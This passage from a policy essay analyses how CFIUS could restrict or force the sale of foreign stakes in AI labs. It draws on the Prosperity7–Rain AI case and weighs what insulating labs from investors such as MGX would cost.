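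The last route is a government order. Heifetz and Grotto (2025) explain in *CFIUS and the “America First” Investment Policy* that CFIUS approval protects an investor from later action. But if the parties to a deal within its jurisdiction never filed, CFIUS can act at any time, including by forcing a sale. Of the more than 10,000 transactions within its jurisdiction each year, CFIUS reviews 300 to 500 and intervenes in a few dozen.

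CFIUS probably could not make MGX sell shares it bought on the stock market with no special rights, because such a purchase gives MGX neither control nor special access. An earlier private investment that came with technical briefings would be more vulnerable to a forced sale. Outsiders can't tell whether MGX filed any of its investments with CFIUS, which generally keeps its cases confidential.

### A forced sale: Prosperity7 and Rain AI

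Prosperity7, a venture capital arm of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, led a $25 million funding round for the AI chip start-up Rain. The round took place in February 2022, according to Clarke's *CFIUS review leads to AI startup losing Saudi backing*. On November 30, 2023, Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* reported, citing unnamed sources, that CFIUS had told the fund to unwind the deal sometime in the previous year. The instruction therefore came between 9 and 21 months after the round.

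Prosperity7 sold its entire stake to Grep VC, an American investment firm, according to EnterpriseAM. The price and CFIUS's reasons are not public.

The Rain case shows that CFIUS will require a complete exit from a young AI company even after the investor's money has arrived. It is weak evidence about a small shareholder in a company worth more than a trillion dollars, because Rain was a chip designer rather than a frontier lab and Prosperity7 had led its funding round. The delay also points to a risk for labs, since an investor with access to technical information could learn a great deal in 9 months.

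### What insulation and divestment would cost

The most obvious drawback is lost capital. Labs will keep needing money, and Anthropic alone has $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Money that the United States turns away may also go to a competitor. On May 31, 2024, six months after the Rain story appeared, Prosperity7 became the only foreign investor in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu, according to *Thicker Than Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, 2025). The timing does not prove that the forced sale caused the investment.

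Anthropic has financial room because, by Mowshowitz's account, it had spent very little of the $141 billion it raised before the listing. By Zinner's figures, it can also still draw up to $12.5 billion from Google and AMD if it meets their conditions. OpenAI has less room, which is a reason to limit its investors' rights before considering a sale of their stakes.

Reviews would also slow funding. Heifetz and Grotto warn that the CFIUS process can consume a significant part of the money a start-up raises, and that investors commonly stay below 10% because of a CFIUS threshold. Heifetz represents clients before CFIUS, so he knows the costs well but also sees them from the investors' side. A FOCI-style review of every foreign shareholder would add to the delay. The government could offer a standard set of passive terms and quickly approve any investor that accepted them, which would leave it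 more time to review investors that want more than those terms allow.

Giving approved directors power over research is a more serious drawback. An outside director who knows little about AI might delay a safe project or miss a dangerous one. Friedman recommends candidates who understand security rules, business and the company's technical field. Few people are likely to meet all three conditions, and DCSA also considers how many other boards a candidate serves on.

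A lab might also fear that officials would use these directors to influence its policies. Anthropic has particular reason to worry after its dispute with the Pentagon. The best way to address this is to limit the directors' special authority to foreign access and foreign dealings, and to leave research priorities and usage policies to the whole board. A security control agreement allows this, but a proxy agreement does not, because it has the approved Americans run the company. Proxy agreements should therefore be reserved for cases of foreign control.

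Foreign customers might object too. SpaceX warned in its listing documents that foreign governments and businesses could avoid it if they saw it as too close to the US government or military, Washington Technology reports. A lab with DCSA-approved directors could face the same suspicion. Publishing the limits on those directors' powers would help a little, but some customers would probably still leave.

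Other governments could retaliate against American investors. The UAE could delay Microsoft's data centers, for example, and Japan could examine American purchases of its technology companies more closely. Some people in the Middle East already see American restrictions on foreign investors as discrimination. EnterpriseAM described the Rain sale as part of an effort to block Arab money from strategic industries.

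The United States would have a better answer if it applied the same limits to every foreign investor with the same rights and published its reasons for treating any country more strictly. The record after Rain is also fairly reassuring, because Saudi Arabia kept investing in American AI, and Humain put $3 billion into xAI about two years later. Forcing MGX to sell its Anthropic stake would be a much bigger provocation, because the stake is worth roughly a thousand times as much as the whole Rain funding round. Abu Dhabi would still have to weigh any retaliation against its need for American chips.
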